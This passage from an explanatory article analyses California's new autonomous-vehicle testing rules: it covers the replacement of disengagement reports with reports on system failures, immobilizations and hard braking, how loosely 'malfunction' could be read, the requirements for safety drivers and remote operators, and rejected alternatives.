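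Each report gives the date, time, cause and coordinates, which are precise to about 11 meters. The company sorts causes into categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users, and explains them in plain language. The old rule also required companies to identify who initiated the takeover, but the new list of required details omits this, so outsiders may no longer be able to tell active takeovers from passive ones.

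The new rule is much stricter in one respect. Companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened, whereas the old rule let them leave out takeovers that a simulation suggested were unnecessary. The DMV can also request camera footage, sensor data and the system's steering and braking commands from the 30 seconds before a failure, which would let its staff check a company's account of a takeover.

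An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the vehicle was stuck, how they tried to move it, and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. If a remote assistant gives advice and the car then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't seem to meet the definition, so a robotaxi could get such advice ten times a day without appearing in these reports.

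The hard-braking report covers only roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes many of the city streets robotaxis use. The California DMV chose faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. A company must report when the ADS brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (7 miles per hour).

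These reports could be quite informative, because they include what the ADS identified as the reason to brake, how far away the object was and how fast the car was closing on it. If a car is 30 meters behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 meters per second, it needs to brake at only about 1.7 meters per second squared to avoid a collision, so braking three times as hard suggests an overreaction. If the gap is 8 meters at the same closing speed, it needs to brake at more than 6, which suggests that the object appeared suddenly or that the software detected it late. Companies can also answer "no recognized object," which would reveal the needless braking that worried Uber's engineers.

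Companies must now report supervised and driverless test miles separately every month. The quarterly reports also cover deployed fleets, which the old statistics left out. Anyone who obtains the new reports could calculate how many miles a commercial robotaxi fleet drives between immobilizations.

For crashes, California relies on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes that happen while an ADS is on or within 30 seconds after it switches off. The June 2025 version gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes and until the following month to report those with only property damage above $1,000. Companies must send California the full report for each crash in the state, and must keep doing so even if the federal agency withdraws its order.

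Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law, even on an empty street. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the driving dangerous.

The testing rules don't require the DMV to publish the new reports. Companies must supply a version with confidential business information removed, and the public may be able to obtain that version through a records request. The old disengagement reports were useful to outsiders largely because the DMV put them on its website. The public could therefore end up knowing less, even if the new reports give the DMV better evidence.

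### The last disengagement report

The disengagement reports for the year to November 2025 appear to be the last. Under the old schedule, companies would have reported by January 1, 2027, on the year to November 2026, but the adopted testing rules don't require this. Nor do they require a final report on the months before the change. Section 227.50, which used to define a reportable disengagement, now covers hearings for companies that the DMV has refused a permit.

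Companies therefore did not have to file either kind of takeover report on a regular schedule for almost nine months, from December 2025 until late August 2026. The DMV will still get some of the missing data, because a company applying for a driverless testing permit must list its system failures from the previous year.

Researchers can't combine the old and new figures into one series. If a company reported 100 disengagements in 2025 and reports 40 system failures in 2027 over the same distance, its software may have improved, or the other 60 takeovers may no longer count.

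### Why the DMV changed its mind

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed keeping disengagement reports but requiring them monthly instead of annually. It then received 80 written comments and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco. By December, it had replaced disengagements with system failures in the proposal. The DMV explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that commenters had recommended this change to avoid overreporting of routine events.

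The companies had argued this for years. In its comments, Daimler Truck opposed monthly reports on disengagements and braking, and suggested that the state rely on safety cases, federal crash reports and police notices. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, commented that the proposed definition of a disengagement was too broad and would mislead the public. It preferred quarterly reports on objective events, published alongside figures for human drivers.

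The California DMV accepted much of this reasoning. In its final explanation, it wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. It described the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports. Because the industry supplied both the main objection to the old metric and the idea for its replacement, the new metric deserves close examination. But the companies were right that the total number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety.

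The DMV's description of the former rule is less convincing. The DMV wrote that the rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." But for a car with a safety driver, it covered only failures of the technology and takeovers that safe operation required. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) describes the reports in the same way. The DMV had worded the rule to exclude routine disengagements.

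The DMV may have been thinking of its own April 2025 proposal, since that was the definition Aurora called too broad. It may also have been thinking of the reports companies filed. The old wording was vague enough that some cautious companies seem to have reported nearly every takeover, so the data included many routine ones. That was a reason to clarify the definition or audit the reports, but it doesn't show that takeovers needed for safety were uninformative.

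### Three takeovers under both rules

The difference between the rules depends on which takeovers they cover. Here are three that a safety driver might make on an ordinary shift:

| Takeover | Old rule | New rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor fails and the car asks the driver to take over | Reportable | Reportable |
| The car brakes jerkily and the driver takes over for comfort | Not reportable | Not reportable |
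| The driver brakes for a pedestrian the software hasn't noticed | Reportable | Unclear |

The sensor fault counts as a failure of the technology under the old rule and as a malfunction under the new one. The company would file it as a hardware problem.

The comfort takeover also gets the same treatment under both rules, as long as the jerky braking isn't a symptom of a fault. The DMV wanted to exclude this kind of event, but the old text already did.

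The pedestrian case is difficult under the new rule because the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned. The old rule plainly covered it because safe operation required the driver to take immediate control.

There is a good argument that it did. Detecting and responding to objects is part of the driving task, so a system that misses a pedestrian isn't performing that task reliably. The definition covers "degraded" performance, and software issues are one of the categories of causes. The DMV also said it wanted data on safety-critical situations, and missing a pedestrian is clearly one.

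But a company could argue in good faith that nothing malfunctioned. In ordinary engineering usage, a malfunction means that something stopped working as designed. Software that has never been able to recognize a person in a wheelchair at dusk may be working as designed, just not well enough. Safety engineers distinguish "functional safety," which deals with faults, from "safety of the intended function," which deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The same California rules require companies to address both in their safety cases, so the people who wrote the rules knew the distinction.

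The phrase "on a sustained basis" also helps the company, which could call it a momentary lapse if the car misses one pedestrian and then drives normally for the rest of the day. The term comes from SAE's standard on driving automation, which excludes brief lapses caused by the design limits of Level 1 and 2 systems. The standard doesn't mention such lapses at higher levels, which could mean that they count there or that the term was meant for broken parts. The deployment rules in the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) slightly favor the second reading. They require the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car to respond to "evident" system failures, which suggests problems that a person could notice in the vehicle itself.

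If the Tempe test drive had taken place in California under the new rules, and Vasquez had looked up in time to brake, the state might never have learned of the near miss, which would have been an important warning about Uber's software. The software failed to predict Herzberg's path because of how its designers had programmed it. No part of the system had broken, so Uber could have argued that there was no malfunction and therefore no system failure to report. The hard-braking report wouldn't have covered the event either, because it counts braking by the ADS, not by the driver.

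In the Munich field test, the safety driver took over 30 times in 236 kilometers. Under a narrow reading, only two of those takeovers would clearly count, both after the connection between the software and the vehicle dropped out during a steering maneuver. That reading would leave out the takeover after the van lost track of a bus and began to accelerate into it. A broad reading could include up to 24 takeovers, leaving out only the six in which the van was driving safely. The same test could therefore produce one system failure every 118 kilometers or one every 10.

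The DMV wanted to remove precautionary takeovers, the p in the earlier formula for the disengagement rate, f(1 − s) + p. Under the broad reading, it largely succeeds. The narrow reading also removes much of f(1 − s), the hazardous failures that the driver corrected, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

Simulation could also affect what companies report again. The rule prevents a company from leaving out a failure because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome, but it doesn't obviously prevent the company from using a replay to decide whether there was a failure. If the replay shows the software detecting the pedestrian half a second after the driver braked, the company might conclude that the system was working normally.

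The broad reading seems better because it fits the DMV's stated purpose. But the DMV's explanation also excludes "conservative safety practices," and a company could classify many early takeovers that way. The DMV could remove most of the doubt by telling companies to report every takeover in which the ADS had failed to detect, or respond correctly to, something it might have hit. Until it does, two companies with identical cars could again report very different numbers.

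### What a company must do to remove the driver

The new reports also form part of a company's application to test without safety drivers. The company must list its system failures, hard braking and crashes from the previous year. It must also have completed at least 50,000 supervised miles (500,000 for heavy trucks and 10,000 for vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour).

The rules set no maximum failure rate. A company with 50 system failures in 50,000 miles would meet the mileage requirement, as would a company with none, though the California DMV can refuse a permit if it considers the risk unreasonable. A fixed limit would be hard to justify while companies can interpret "failure" so differently, and it would encourage them to interpret the word narrowly.

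Aurora told the California DMV that mileage doesn't reliably indicate whether a system can operate safely, and that the safety case should provide the evidence instead. James Kaen, a member of the public, wanted lower mileage minimums for companies with proven safety records. The DMV kept the minimums and said that they ensure a sufficient base of evidence. Aurora has the stronger statistical argument, since 50,000 supervised miles can't establish a low rate of driverless crashes. But the minimums are still useful because they give engineers and regulators some experience of the car on the roads where it will operate without a driver.

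The DMV relies more on the safety case. A company must describe its evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. It must also explain how it tests its system, manages risks, investigates incidents and maintains the fleet. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the description. It doesn't require the company to submit all the underlying evidence, which it said could be highly technical and voluminous, so reviewers will see a summary unless they ask for more.

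Software updates are a weak point. A company with a driverless testing permit must apply again, after at least 25,000 more supervised miles for a light vehicle, if it wants to make changes such as these:

- operating in a new area or on a new type of road
- raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- driving at different hours
- using a different model of vehicle

The list covers new software only if it introduces one of the listed changes. The DMV originally proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change. It dropped this after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that the paperwork would be burdensome. Both complaints were reasonable because developers change their software constantly, but the cars on the road may be running a later version than the one the state approved.

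If problems appear, the DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet, the hours it operates or the roads it uses, and can require it to put a safety driver back in the car under certain conditions. Previously, the DMV had to choose between doing nothing and suspending the permit.

### Rules for the people

The rules describe the safety driver's monitoring duties more fully than before, and the DMV expects companies to match each driver's training and experience to the technical maturity of the system. Truck drivers must also follow the usual limits on working hours and enroll in drug and alcohol testing.

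For cars, however, the testing rules don't limit how long a safety driver can work or require breaks, a second person or a camera to monitor attention. Uber's 2018 test program could easily have met most of these provisions. Companies also don't have to estimate how many hazardous failures their drivers miss. A company might discuss supervision when it describes its safety case, but the state has no standard figure to request.

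The rules cover fatigue more thoroughly for remote drivers than for safety drivers. A company that uses remote drivers must explain how it assesses the risk of fatigue and reduces the errors that result. The difference is odd, because a tired safety driver is also dangerous and has to notice problems as well as respond to them. Remote drivers must also hold a state permit, have a driving record as clean as a safety driver's, and complete training for each kind of task they perform.

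The requirements for remote assistants are lighter because the ADS keeps driving while they advise it. They need an ordinary license and training for the requests they handle. The DMV had proposed permits for them too, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Both kinds of remote worker must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there. An application to operate without a driver must give the average and maximum delay in the connection between the vehicle and its remote assistants.

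### Objections and alternatives

Two members of the public, Jerome Strach and an anonymous "Concerned Citizen", wanted tougher rules. They proposed a strike system in which the California DMV would record close calls that a car had failed to avoid. After more than three accidents, a company would face a public hearing and could lose its permit. The DMV rejected a fixed number as too rigid and said that safety cases, regular reports and its power to suspend permits would let it respond to dangerous patterns.

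The DMV was right about the fixed number. At Waymo's current rate, a fleet would have its fourth injury crash after about 6 million miles, while human drivers would have about 23 over the same distance. A large fleet would therefore soon reach the limit even if it was much safer than the traffic around it. But the state could have set a crash rate per mile that triggers a hearing, which would treat large and small fleets alike. The proposal to record close calls also had merit, since a crash count misses them and the definition of a system failure may now miss them too.

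In 2024 California's legislature passed AB 3061, which would have required companies to report collisions, traffic violations and disengagements during both testing and commercial service. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. If he had signed it, the DMV could not have ended disengagement reporting on its own.

Other authorities don't offer a ready substitute for disengagement reports. The federal crash-reporting order applies nationwide, but it doesn't cover takeovers that prevent a collision. Under Britain's code of practice for automated vehicle trials, which is guidance rather than law, a trained safety driver or operator should be ready to take control, and the organization running the trial should record data and publish a version of its safety case. The British public therefore gets an explanation of why a trial should be safe, which Californians aren't guaranteed,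 but no regular count of how often somebody had to step in.
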